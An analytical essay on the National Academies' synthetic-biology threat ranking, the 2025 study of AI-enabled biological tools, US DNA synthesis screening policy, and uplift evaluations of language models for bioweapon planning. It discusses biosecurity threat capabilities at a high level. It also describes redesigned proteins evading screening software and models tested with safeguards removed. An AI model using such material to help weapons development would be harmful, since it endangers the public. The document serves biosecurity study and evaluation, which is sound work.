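Officials had been getting conflicting advice. James Clapper had discussed genome editing alongside weapons of mass destruction, and in the same year both JASON and the president's council of science advisers described biotechnology as a new and significant threat. The National Academies noted that others disagreed, including Kathleen Vogel, who studies weapons programmes. These sceptics argued that natural pathogens might be easier to use and just as harmful, so the new techniques had not changed the danger much so far.

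The Defense Department asked the committee what security concerns lay ahead, when they would arise, and what the government could do about them. At a public meeting, department representatives said they most needed a tool for judging any use of synthetic biology that came to their attention. The committee published a draft of that tool in August 2017, invited comments, and used a revised version to produce the ranking.

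The committee used only open sources, so outside biologists could take part and anyone can read the result, unlike the Department of Homeland Security's classified bioterrorism model. But the committee had no classified information about who might want to misuse biology, and it therefore insisted that "this study is not a threat assessment". It also avoided the word "risk" and used "concern" instead. The National Academies' *A Proposed Framework for Identifying Potential Biodefense Vulnerabilities Posed by Synthetic Biology* (2017) defines "concern" as the extent to which the committee believed that a hypothetical use was realistically achievable and could do harm for which the Department of Defense might want to prepare.

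### The framework of 2017

The draft framework was a large table. Its rows listed technologies and their applications, such as genome editing, and its columns listed seven factors that might raise or lower concern. Three factors dealt with misuse and four with defence.

The committee considered and rejected other methods. Most earlier assessors had ranked pathogens, but many uses of synthetic biology involve no pathogen. The reviewers of the DHS model had suggested red teaming in 2008, but the committee thought such open-ended exercises would help little, because there were few real cases to learn from and players could imagine almost unlimited misuses. It also doubted that anyone could draw general conclusions from a set of scenarios.

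By 2018 the committee had reduced the seven factors to four, with a single factor for defence, and had switched from grading technologies to grading capabilities. As Denton wrote in *NASEM Report*, a review for a biodefence newsletter, much of the earlier literature had concentrated on dual-use technologies. Grading a technology is awkward because the same tool can help to cure a disease or to cause one. A capability such as "making existing bacteria more dangerous" specifies the harm, so assessors can ask how close anyone is to causing it.

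### The four factors

*Usability of the technology* concerns how easily someone could use the tools for this purpose, given their cost, their reliability and the gaps in what scientists know. The committee also considered how fast the tools were improving, so a technique that was still hard to use could cause more concern if many companies were trying to improve it.

*Usability as a weapon* concerns whether the product of the laboratory work could hurt people, how many it could hurt, and how confident an attacker could be that it would work. A technique may be routine in research and still be useless as a weapon. The American and Soviet programmes spent much of their effort on turning laboratory results into usable weapons.

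*Requirements of actors* covers the expertise, money and organisation that an attack would take. The committee used it to assess what sort of people could carry out an attack, and did not consider whether any such people wanted to.

*Potential for mitigation* covers whether the authorities could deter or prevent an attack, notice that it had happened, trace it to the culprit and treat the victims. A high level of concern here means that defence would be difficult.

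### From four grades to one level

The committee first analysed each capability separately, describing it in words factor by factor. It then compared the capabilities and gave each an overall level of concern, without using numerical weights. In 2017 it had warned against using the framework as a checklist or algorithm, or treating every cell of the table as equally important. Some factors matter only if another is present, and the importance of each varies from case to case.

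One of the capabilities at the top of the ranking shows what this leaves to judgement. "Making biochemicals via in situ synthesis" means using microbes to produce harmful substances inside the human body. According to Denton, the committee's level of concern was medium for usability as a weapon and for the requirements of actors, medium-high for the usability of the technology, and high for mitigation. Suppose that medium counts as 3, medium-high as 4 and high as 5. (The committee assigned no such numbers.) The average is:

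(4 + 3 + 3 + 5) ÷ 4 = 3.75

That is a little below medium-high. An assessor who thinks an attack is only as feasible as its hardest step would grade the capability 3, and one who goes by the most worrying factor would grade it 5. All three rules are defensible, and the committee's result is closest to that of going by the most worrying factor.

Kristala Jones Prather, a chemical engineer on the committee, later explained the grade at a workshop. According to the National Academies' *Strategies for Identifying and Addressing Vulnerabilities Posed by Synthetic Biology* (2019), she said the technique would not be easy to use effectively, but that doctors might struggle to recognise what was wrong and investigators to find who was responsible. Her reason is coherent but fits poorly with the committee's summary, which describes all three of the top capabilities as resting on technology and knowledge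 "readily available to a wide array of actors". Patrick Boyle, another member, said at the report's launch that this capability's level of concern had surprised him most.

### The twelve capabilities

The table gives the whole ranking, with the reasons from the National Academies' summary. A metabolic pathway is a chain of chemical reactions that a cell uses to turn one substance into another.

| Relative level of concern | Capabilities | Reason for the level |
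|---|---|---|
| Highest | Re-creating known pathogenic viruses; making existing bacteria more dangerous; making biochemicals via in situ synthesis | Usable technology for the first two; for the third, a novelty that challenges defences |
| Moderate to high | Manufacturing chemicals or biochemicals by exploiting natural metabolic pathways; making existing viruses more dangerous | Available technology, but limits of biology and skill |
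| Moderate | Manufacturing chemicals or biochemicals by creating novel metabolic pathways; modifying the human microbiome; modifying the human immune system; modifying the human genome | Conceivable, but more futuristic and held back by gaps in knowledge |
| Lower | Re-creating known pathogenic bacteria; creating new pathogens | Major difficulties of design and execution |
| Minimal | Modifying the human genome using human gene drives | Impractical, because it would take generations |

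The committee ranked "creating new pathogens" near the bottom because scientists did not know enough to design one, although public discussion often concentrates on wholly new diseases and the CIA's 2003 panel had also feared them. Re-creating a known virus was of high concern and re-creating a known bacterium of low concern, even though the purpose is the same, because bacteria are much harder to re-create. Feasibility clearly counted for a great deal in the ranking, so the capabilities at the top are not necessarily those that would do the most damage.

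### Why human gene drives came last

A gene drive is a stretch of DNA that parents pass on to nearly all their offspring instead of the usual half. It can therefore spread through a population even if it doesn't benefit its carriers. Some researchers hope to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that carry malaria, but someone might also imagine using one to spread a harmful trait among people.

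The committee's objection was that a gene drive travels only through sexual reproduction, and human generations are long. Suppose that one person in a thousand somehow already carried a perfect drive, and that every child with at least one carrier for a parent inherited it. The share of carriers would roughly double in each generation at first, and after *n* generations it would be:

1 − 0.999^(2ⁿ)

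The share of people carrying the trait reaches 40 percent after nine generations and 64 percent after ten. At 25 years per generation, most people would carry it after about 250 years. In the United States, the starting share would require more than 300,000 carriers.

This weakness alone kept the grade low. Even if the laboratory work became trivial, the result would be useless as a weapon, so better tools would not raise the capability's ranking. A single factor had also been decisive for in situ synthesis, but there it raised the grade. It would be hard to produce both grades with fixed weights, which is a fair argument for the committee's approach.

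The low grade applies only to gene drives in humans. The Defense Department had asked about direct threats to human health and to troops' ability to do their jobs, so the committee did not grade attacks on crops, livestock or the environment. Gene drives could spread faster in mosquitoes, which can pass through ten generations in a year, than in people. Denton pointed out that gene drives in animals, plants or insects could also have significant effects on human health. The ranking therefore does not show that gene drives in general are harmless.

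### Watching the obstacles

The Defense Department had asked when each danger would arrive, and in 2017 the committee still planned to sort its findings into the present, the next five years and later. The final ranking covers only the present. According to the National Academies' *If Misused, Synthetic Biology Could Expand the Possibility of Creating New Weapons* (2018), the committee's chairman, the microbiologist Michael Imperiale, said nobody could predict the timing because it depended on commercial and academic work and on advances in other fields.

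The committee did not predict dates. For every capability except human gene drives, it listed the bottlenecks and barriers that kept the capability from being more worrying, along with the kinds of research that might remove them. A capability's grade may depend on one obstacle, so if the rest of the work is already easy, concern should rise as soon as a laboratory overcomes that obstacle. Officials with limited time can therefore follow a few lines of research instead of all of biology. The committee also marked advances it expected companies to pursue for profit, since those would probably come whether or not any government wanted them.

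Lemon and Relman's committee had feared that a ranking would be out of date within months. The list of obstacles is a reasonable response because later assessors can use it to judge when to change a grade. Even without a predicted date, outsiders can also check whether anyone has removed a named obstacle. The 2018 committee called its analysis "a snapshot in time" and recommended that the department and its partners keep monitoring the field, but monitoring published science will not reveal an obstacle that someone has overcome in secret.

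### What a relative level leaves out

The committee gave no probabilities. The three capabilities at its highest level worried it more than the other nine, but this does not mean that an attack is likely. The order could be the same whether all twelve dangers were negligible or all were grave. The study also did not compare synthetic biology with other kinds of threat, such as influenza or ordinary explosives. Like the DHS scores, the ranking could help officials divide a budget but not decide how large it should be.

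Numerical scores might have been worse than grades in words, because for organisms that nobody has made they would have been guesses that looked precise. With grades in words, readers can at least see that they are reading opinions. The committee openly defined the level of concern as the relative intensity of its own opinion.

Later accounts blurred that distinction. CIDRAP's *New report spotlights top synthetic biology threats* described the five levels accurately, but its headline used "threats", a word the committee had avoided. A 2024 article by Kavita Berger and two former committee members, Diane DiEuliis and Imperiale, combines the top two levels into one group of capabilities "high on the list".

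The ranking's omission of intent matters more than its lack of numbers. If intelligence officers knew of a group working seriously on a capability the committee graded moderate, and of nobody interested in those at the top, the moderate one should come first. The committee accepted this and expected the department to combine the ranking with classified information about real groups. It had also planned a partly closed workshop for October 2018 where federal officials could discuss the findings. The public record of that workshop contains only unclassified highlights, which the department reviewed before release, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone re-ordered the list.

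### Who did the grading

Because the method had no fixed weights, the choice of members mattered a great deal. The thirteen members included microbiologists, engineers, a risk analyst, the director of New York State's public health laboratory and specialists from two national-security laboratories. DiEuliis worked at the National Defense University and Gigi Gronvall at a health-security centre. Judging by their listed posts, none was a historian or social scientist, although researchers in those fields had done most of the work on why past weapons programmes struggled.

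Boyle was head of design at Ginkgo Bioworks, a synthetic-biology company, and the National Academies disclosed a conflict of interest for him. He told The Michigan Daily that he had made about ten genes during his doctorate, less than ten years earlier, while his team at Ginkgo now designed tens of thousands every month. He thought this gave him a sense of what attackers with large teams and plenty of money could do. It probably did, and that is useful, but his experience at Ginkgo is a poor guide to what a few people in a rented room could do.

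David Walt, one of the outside reviewers, had been on the committee until he resigned in March 2017, according to the National Academies' page for the project. He reviewed both the final report and the record of the workshop. There is no sign that this overlap changed any grade.

The committee hoped its framework would make different analysts' assessments more consistent. A second group, chosen differently, could test this by grading the same twelve capabilities using the same four factors and seeing how many grades match. If most did, readers could trust the method more.

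### The case from tacit knowledge

The committee concluded that synthetic biology would let a wider range of people engineer pathogens, and in less time. Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who both studied the American and Soviet weapons programmes, think such claims underrate tacit knowledge.

Their argument starts from how often well-funded programmes failed. According to a summary on Eukaryote Writes Blog of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, the organisations neither kept such knowledge nor shared it effectively. Promising results took extremely long to develop and often came to nothing. If states with thousands of staff could not pass on skills between their own departments, a small group relying on published papers and purchased supplies should have even more trouble acquiring them.

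*Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) extended the argument to the new techniques, using a classification that divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. The first could in principle be written down but has not been. The second is bodily skill, like balancing on a bicycle, which people have to practise. The third belongs to a team whose members know different things and have learned to work together. Cheaper DNA and online databases do little to help people acquire the second and third kinds.

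Jefferson and colleagues' best evidence is from iGEM, an international competition in which undergraduates build simple biological systems from standard parts. Although the students have proper laboratories and guidance from professors, one gave up plans to do laboratory work after a few weeks because there was no time to learn the basics. A researcher who followed two teams in 2009 saw many cycles of failed experiments, and found that a part that worked in one laboratory could not be relied on to work in another. Jefferson and colleagues also note that engineers build aircraft from well-understood standard components, but this has not enabled members of the public to build airliners.

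They also suggest that the opposite belief came from the founders of synthetic biology, who told funders that the field would make biology easy for anyone to engineer. Security officials believed them. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* describes the resulting awkwardness. If tacit knowledge still matters, both the danger from outsiders and the founders' achievement are smaller.

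An invented calculation shows how much depends on the number of skilled steps that remain. Suppose that a project has five such steps, and that a newcomer has an even chance of managing each. The chance of getting through all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. A trained scientist who succeeds nine times in ten at each step has a 59 percent chance. Now suppose that new tools remove some of the steps altogether:

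| Skilled steps left | Newcomer's chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| 5 | 3% |
| 4 | 6% |
| 3 | 13% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 1 | 50% |

The first improvement adds three percentage points and the last adds 25. In this calculation, easier tools make hardly any difference to outsiders for a long time, and then the change comes quickly, which supports the committee's advice to keep watching. The calculation does not account for outsiders trying again and learning from their failures.

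Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument is strong for small groups without scientific training. Aum Shinrikyo had money and scientists and still failed with biological weapons. The argument is weaker for governments, which can hire skilled people and wait for results, and for insiders who already have the skills, such as the Army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters. Much of the evidence is also old. The major programmes ended decades ago, and between the iGEM study of 2009 and the ranking of 2018, work that had once taken a whole doctorate became a service that companies provided in bulk. Lacking a skill no longer stops someone who can buy it as a service, although buying it does bring them to a supplier's notice.

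The committee cited Vogel and Jefferson in its opening pages, and in its 2017 framework it told assessors to consider how much hands-on training and tacit knowledge a task required. The disagreement is therefore about how much weight tacit knowledge should get. It entered the ranking as one consideration within a factor, and readers cannot tell how far it lowered any grade. The critics have the stronger argument about untrained terrorists, and the top of the ranking probably overstates the danger they pose. The committee's order is more plausible for hostile states, which the Defense Department also has to consider. A separate ranking for each kind of attacker would have been more useful, and the committee could have attempted it without secret information.

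### What followed

The National Academies briefed members of Congress and their staff on the findings. At the October workshop, Christian Hassell, the Defense Department official who had requested the study, said that the framework was useful to his department's thinking and that other agencies were exploring different ways to apply it.

Much of the workshop was about defences. Douglas Densmore, an engineer on the committee, proposed that computers could learn to spot suspicious patterns of activity. Other participants doubted that companies would share the data, and one asked how anyone would collect enough examples of malicious behaviour to train such a system. A suggestion to register people who practise synthetic biology met more resistance. One committee member thought enforcement would be unwieldy and bring too little benefit, and another participant feared that regulation would drive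 research abroad.

*Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies*, by DiEuliis, Imperiale and Berger (2024), is the fullest return to the subject. It applies the four factors to research done since 2018. The committee had named limited understanding of the microbiome, the community of microbes that live in and on the body, as the main obstacle to misusing it. DiEuliis and her colleagues found that researchers had since overcome several of the obstacles, and that American regulators had approved two treatments based on the microbiome. They judged that this might raise concern about the usability of the technology. But the effects of most such treatments wear off quickly, so the barrier to use as a weapon could remain.

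The framework worked here as its designers intended. The committee had named an obstacle, later readers could see that it was shrinking, and the four factors kept them from treating progress in medicine as progress in weapons. These readers did not give the change a new overall grade, however. They also examined living building materials, such as concrete that repairs itself with the help of microbes, and thought the danger of misuse was low because the research was at an early stage.

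DiEuliis and colleagues concluded that the framework was probably good enough for new developments involving conventional biological agents. They thought it less suitable for technologies that threaten a country's economy more than its people's health. They also wanted future assessors to weigh benefits as well as dangers. The 2018 committee had left benefits out, partly because it did not want to imply that anyone should curtail legitimate research. Assessors have since applied the framework's four factors to biological tools that use artificial intelligence.

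Nobody seems to have published a new ranking of all twelve capabilities. Two members of the original committee and a colleague from the National Academies wrote the 2024 article, so it does not test whether other people would reach the same grades. Eight years after the ranking, the Defense Department's public guide to the field still describes the biology of 2018.

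## The 2018 framework applied to AI-enabled biological tools

In March 2025 the National Academies returned to the 2018 framework to examine artificial intelligence (AI). Michael Imperiale, who had chaired the 2018 committee, co-chaired the new one with Lynda Stuart, who had run a protein-design institute at the University of Washington. The Defense Department paid for this study too, according to the academies' news release, *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025).

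The committee studied AI-enabled biological tools, which are trained on biological data such as DNA sequences and protein structures. The best known, AlphaFold, predicts a protein's shape from the order of its building blocks. The committee left out general language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which are trained mostly on ordinary text, except as assistants that might one day help people operate the biological tools.

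### The 2025 study

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI called for the study that became the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). Officials asked for a balanced account of benefits and risks, and the study committee heard outside experts at three public meetings between August and October 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, two months before the committee published its report.

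The committee again worked without classified information, and it described its report as "not intended to be a threat assessment". It reviewed what the tools could do and intended officials to combine its findings with the 2018 framework's four factors when judging the overall danger. The findings mostly concern the first factor, how usable the technology is, and include much less about who might misuse it.

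Imperiale also co-wrote the 2024 article that applied the four factors to newer research, so neither study tests the framework independently.

### ∆AI, the measure of added capability

The 2018 committee had graded how much each capability worried it. The 2025 committee asked what AI in particular contributes, and wrote the answer as ∆AI, using the mathematical sign for a difference. It is a form of uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with a tool than with what was already available:

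∆AI = what people can do with AI-enabled biological tools − what they could do without them

The National Academies committee described ∆AI in words and gave it no unit. To locate it, the committee used the engineering cycle of designing, building, testing and learning from the result. It found the largest gain in generating ideas and designing, and a smaller one in learning from data. The tools did not necessarily make it easier to build and test a design, which must be physically made before it can cause harm.

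Suppose a company wants a better enzyme for washing powder, and needs four months to design it and sixteen to make and test candidates (the numbers are invented). An AI tool that made design instantaneous would shorten the project from 20 months to 16, a saving of a fifth. If the tool also proposed better candidates and so halved the testing, the project would take eight months. The size of ∆AI therefore depends largely on whether better designs reduce the laboratory work. The committee thought they had not yet reduced it enough to remove the obstacle. It said that tools or automated laboratories that greatly reduced testing, or made it unnecessary, would be a significant development.

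∆AI measures only the danger that AI adds, so it could be large for something that remains nearly impossible. It also needs a fixed baseline. If assessors compared each year's tools with the previous year's and found a 30 percent improvement every time, no single assessment would look alarming, but after five years the tools would be 1.3⁵, or about 3.7, times as capable as at the start.

### Three applications

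The committee judged three possible misuses, from the simplest design problem to the hardest.

| Application | What the tools could do in March 2025 | What limited the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Designing toxins and other single molecules | Already able to design and redesign them | Harm would probably stay local |
| Making existing pathogens more harmful | Perhaps able to model a few specific features | Too little data, and biology too complex to model well |
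| Designing a wholly new virus | No tool could do it | No known dataset from which to train one |

The tools were better at designing toxins than viruses, and toxins could do less harm. A toxin is a single molecule, whereas a virus has many parts that must work together and reproduce inside a living host. The same difference helps defenders, because many medicines are also single proteins. The National Academies noted that turning a computer design into a therapeutic antibody is far easier than turning one into a virus.

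The committee gave an example of how much time AI might save defenders. In 2020, researchers took six weeks after the release of the coronavirus's genome to publish the structure of the protein that vaccines target. The committee thought that current tools could predict a similar structure in hours. In the 2018 framework, AI can therefore increase concern under the first factor and reduce it under the fourth, the potential for mitigation. The committee did not try to calculate which effect is larger.

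The 2018 committee gave "creating new pathogens" a low grade. A later committee still found no tool that could design a wholly new virus, but said that such a tool would bring the most significant AI-enabled increase in the risk of an epidemic or pandemic. The two judgements are consistent, because the low grade reflected the fact that nobody yet knew how to create such pathogens.

### Results since March 2025

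The third judgement no longer holds as the committee worded it. On 6 August 2026 *Science* published a study in which researchers from Stanford and the Arc Institute used AI to design the genomes of 16 working viruses, according to the Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. These viruses infect bacteria, and the work may lead to new treatments. The study does not show that a tool could design a virus capable of causing an epidemic, which was the committee's concern. But "no available tool" referred to viruses in general, and the study appeared less than a year and a half after the committee wrote it.

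Evidence has since supported the committee's first judgement, that the software that companies use to screen orders for synthetic DNA might miss some AI-designed molecules. In October 2025 another study in *Science* reported that some redesigned proteins got past the software in computer tests. The researchers did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and the screening companies had distributed fixes before the paper appeared.

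There is also early evidence that AI can help with laboratory work. In 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, whose head of design had sat on the 2018 committee, connected the language model GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. The system tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds and cut the cost of making a standard protein by about 40 percent, from $698 to $422 a gram. People still had to keep the laboratory running. The experiment is weak evidence about weapons because the protein was harmless, but it involved the building and testing stages, where the committee had found little help from AI. It also used a general language model, which was outside the committee's scope, and that limit may be harder to keep in the next study.

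### The "if-then" strategy

The committee expected its judgements to become outdated and recommended an "if-then" strategy for noticing when they had. Officials would agree in advance to carry out a particular check if a particular dataset or capability appeared. For example, if researchers assembled good data linking the genetic sequences of viruses to the severity of the disease they cause, officials would test whether AI models could now make predictions from it. If a model could "predictably generate" a new virus able to reproduce, they would assess the risk of its use in weapons. Each new assessment would consider all four factors in the 2018 framework, so a technical advance would prompt an assessment without determining its result.

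The committee put data first because a tool can learn only from what scientists have measured. AlphaFold learned from about 200,000 protein structures in a public database that laboratories had been filling for decades. Anyone watching that database could have seen the data for such a tool accumulating, but could not have known when there would be enough. The committee conceded that nobody knows how to calculate how much data a given capability requires.

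The idea descends from the 2018 advice to monitor the bottlenecks behind each grade, but there are several differences:

| | 2018 bottlenecks | 2025 "if-then" strategy |
|---|---|---|
| What officials watch | Obstacles to each capability, including obstacles to its use as a weapon | Datasets and AI models |
| When they get a warning | When someone overcomes an obstacle | Sometimes earlier, when the data for overcoming it appear |
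| What follows | A reason to reconsider the grade | A check agreed in advance |

Agreeing on the check beforehand is the main improvement over monitoring, because it makes it harder for officials to decide that the latest result isn't quite important enough. The gain depends on thresholds, however, and the committee left others to set them. The 16 viruses, for example, are new and they reproduce, but whether the tool makes such viruses "predictably" depends on what success rate that word requires. A strict reader could say that no check had been triggered. Given what the committee said about the importance of this capability, a fresh assessment would have been sensible.

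The strategy would also miss a model whose developers kept their data private, or one that improved through better methods and more computing power without new data. The 2018 list of bottlenecks is the better guide to the stages after design.

The committee also urged the government to build large public collections of biological data for training AI, which it called a priority for American competitiveness. Some of these collections could be the datasets that the strategy treats as warnings. The agency funding such a dataset can arrange the check before anyone collects the data, which reduces the conflict between the two aims. However, the same agencies would be promoting the data and deciding when to worry about them.

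The recommendation was addressed to the Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 the government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### Grading tools one by one

The academies graded capabilities and applications, whereas a 2025 risk index from RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research institute, covers individual biological AI tools. Such an index has to consider what a tool can do and how easily, so it shares the first factor of the 2018 framework. It suits a developer or funder deciding about one tool, because a grade for "making existing viruses more dangerous" is too general for that decision.

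Assessing tools individually also brings back the dual-use problem that led the 2018 committee to stop grading technologies. The other three factors are hard to apply to software alone, because the people using it and the available defences vary. Assessing individual tools does, however, draw attention to whether the developer controls access or anyone can download a copy, which the 2018 factors do not treat separately. A developer can withdraw access to a tool that runs on its own computers but cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

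Restricting access to AI-enabled biological tools can delay legitimate research. Jason McLellan, whose research had contributed to the coronavirus vaccines, told the academies' committee that expert vaccine researchers had at first been unable to use AlphaFold 3 in work on mpox, because its developers had planned to block the design of certain viral sequences. The researchers got permission after several weeks. The committee cited the delay as a warning about unintended effects. It doubted that safeguards inside the tools would deter sophisticated users, and was more interested in the step where a design is turned into a physical product.

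### The screening policy of November 2026

Most laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order, so those companies can check the order and the customer. Private firms began doing this voluntarily after poliovirus was synthesized in 2002, and software for it appeared in the mid-2000s, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). In 2009 the main suppliers formed a consortium with a common screening procedure. The White House science office (OSTP) then required recipients of federal life-sciences funding to buy from suppliers that screen, in its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). The framework came from the same executive order as the academies' study.

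The May 2025 order on biological research required agencies to revise or replace that framework (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). The replacement came 15 months late. In the meantime, the old framework was due to become stricter on 13 October 2026, when suppliers would have to catch sequences with dangerous functions even if they resembled nothing on a government list. Eleven days before that deadline, Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised guidance had not appeared.

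The White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal life-sciences money must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify customers, screen orders with software that NIST has checked, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must not run jobs that the screening has not authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

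Much of this responds to concerns the academies had raised. The 2018 committee had put re-creating known viruses in its highest category, and comparing orders with known sequences is a direct defence against that. It had also judged lists of organisms insufficient. The 2025 committee added that AI made it harder to infer what an unfamiliar sequence does, asked for research into better screening, and warned about benchtop machines that let users bypass the suppliers. Suppliers previously vouched for their own screening. Under the new policy, NIST will define the sequences that matter and have testers try to defeat the screening.

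The policy does less about AI design tools. The Congressional Research Service observes that the policy's duties fall on suppliers and their customers, and not necessarily on the tools' developers. This follows the 2025 committee's reasoning that the danger becomes real only when someone makes the agent. But the committee also called screening an "imperfect control point" and wanted officials to monitor the datasets and models as well.

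*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of coverage in *Science*, reports that specialists mostly welcomed the policy with reservations. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected a heavy burden on universities' biosafety officers. Gigi Gronvall, a member of the 2018 committee, thought screening necessary but wanted more spent on vaccines and hospitals, which would help whether an epidemic was natural or deliberate.

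Like the rules on dual-use research, the policy covers only people who take federal money. Suppliers with private customers may screen every order, but they are not required to, and those that screen carefully must compete with firms that don't. Major American suppliers have endorsed a law covering the whole market, and bills are before both houses of Congress. The policy has no legal force abroad, but foreign companies will have to meet its terms to sell to American grant-holders. Before the policy's release, Hopkins (2026) argued in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that access to the American market might spread screening faster than diplomacy would.

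The policy calls for a review at least every four years, while the if-then strategy would prompt one whenever a new capability appeared. Seventeen months after the academies found that no tool could design a virus, researchers published 16 designed viruses that worked. Officials who waited for the scheduled review could be years late in responding to a change of that size.

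## What evaluations of language models took from the older assessments

The academies' 2025 committee mostly left out general language models, which companies and research institutes were already testing for biological danger. Those tests look much like the older assessments. Some of the similarities can be traced through links such as a shared author, a shared contractor or a citation. Others may be coincidence, since anyone who wants to know how hard a long task is will probably start by breaking it into parts. Similarities with no known link are best described as "resemblances".

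### The documented links

The strongest link is Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm that had studied gain-of-function research for the US government. It began working with developers of language models in February 2023, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the first to ask. Casagrande (2023), in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, described the work to a Senate forum that December. His staff wrote several dozen questions about the knowledge a weapons maker would need. They put each one to the models at least ten times, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. The models got almost all of the questions right at least some of the time. Versions that simulated the models of several months or a year earlier did significantly worse.

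Casagrande also told the forum that these tests left the main question open, because an attacker might find the same knowledge with a search engine or in a library. Two experiments on that question came out in January 2024, and Gryphon helped with both. RAND, which had supplied the research for the Gilmore Commission in 1999, ran one of them. According to *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), Gryphon's staff helped design it and made up 18 of the 45 researchers who played attackers and two of the eight judges. The other was OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). Gryphon wrote its tasks and marking scheme and did the first round of marking, and Casagrande is a co-author. Because both studies relied on the same firm, agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between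 independent studies would be.

The Fink report of 2004 also had a documented influence on the briefing for OpenAI's experiment, though not on how anyone measured the models. Before the experiment, Gryphon trained the participants on dual-use research, including the seven kinds of experiment in the government's 2012 policy, which derive from Fink's seven classes.

RAND's citations are weak evidence that it took its method from the older assessments. It cited Gryphon's gain-of-function study only on the dangers of that research, and the CDC's bioterrorism categories to show that certain information was already public. For its scoring method, RAND cited one of its own papers from 1969, which is older than nearly every assessment in this history.

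### Two experiments from early 2024

RAND's researchers formed 12 teams of three, and each team planned, on paper, a biological attack on behalf of an invented group, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company. Three teams worked on each of four scenarios, one with only the internet and two with the internet and a language model. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours.

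Four biology experts and four security experts then scored how feasible each plan was, from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They used the Delphi method, in which experts score alone, hear the reasons for the highest and lowest scores, and score again. RAND combined the biological and operational scores by multiplying them and taking the square root. A plan that scores 3 on both gets 3, while a plan that scores 5 and 1 gets 2.2. This resembles the old risk formula, because strength in one part cannot make up for failure in another.

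Teams with a model averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 64 percent of the time. None of the plans was good enough for an attacker to rely on. Mouton and colleagues estimated that 12 teams could detect only a difference of about one point or more, and that confirming a gap of 0.22 would take ten times as many teams. Because precision improves with the square root of the sample size, their figures imply closer to twenty times as many.

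In the final results, teams with one of the two models scored 0.88 points higher than the internet-only teams on the operational side of planning an attack, and teams with the other scored 0.25 points lower. Neither difference was statistically significant. These results do not support the preliminary one Casagrande described in December, in which teams with a model did significantly better on that side.

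RAND ran three extra teams with unusual members. Two had a language model but little experience of biology or AI, and they produced the worst and third-worst of the 15 plans. The third, whose members knew language models very well, produced the best. RAND attributed that mainly to the team's careful reading of published research, not to the model. The judges also didn't discuss that plan, and discussion had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. RAND concluded that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a model.

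RAND explained why all the plans were poor by citing a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, of which 36 involved a biological weapon. RAND printed that share as 0.0001 percent, but it is about 0.017 percent. The Gilmore Commission had made the same kind of argument in 1999 using RAND's chronology.

OpenAI tested individuals instead of teams. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half only the internet. Everyone completed five written tasks, one for each stage of making and using a weapon. Each task concerned a different agent, so that nobody learned a whole process. The human graders did not know which participants had used GPT-4.

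On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 higher on average than those without it, and the students 0.25 higher. Neither gain was significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons, although it noted that a test of total accuracy alone would have found a significant difference. The experts' larger gain may come from their special version of GPT-4, which answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version.

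OpenAI doubted that the usual test of statistical significance suited an early-warning system. The test guards against reporting effects that do not exist, but someone running such a system should worry more about missing a real one. OpenAI also called for research on how large a gain would matter. Walsh (2024) thought both experiments had such serious limitations that policymakers should use them to shape better research and not treat them as conclusive.

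### Novices in a real laboratory

Both experiments measured what people could write down. OpenAI acknowledged that information alone does not make a weapon. Critics had stressed tacit knowledge in the debate over the 2018 ranking, and their objection was stronger here because a language model supplies mostly text. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the objection directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

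Between June and August 2025, researchers gave 153 people eight weeks in a working laboratory. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Nobody taught the participants the techniques. They attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease.

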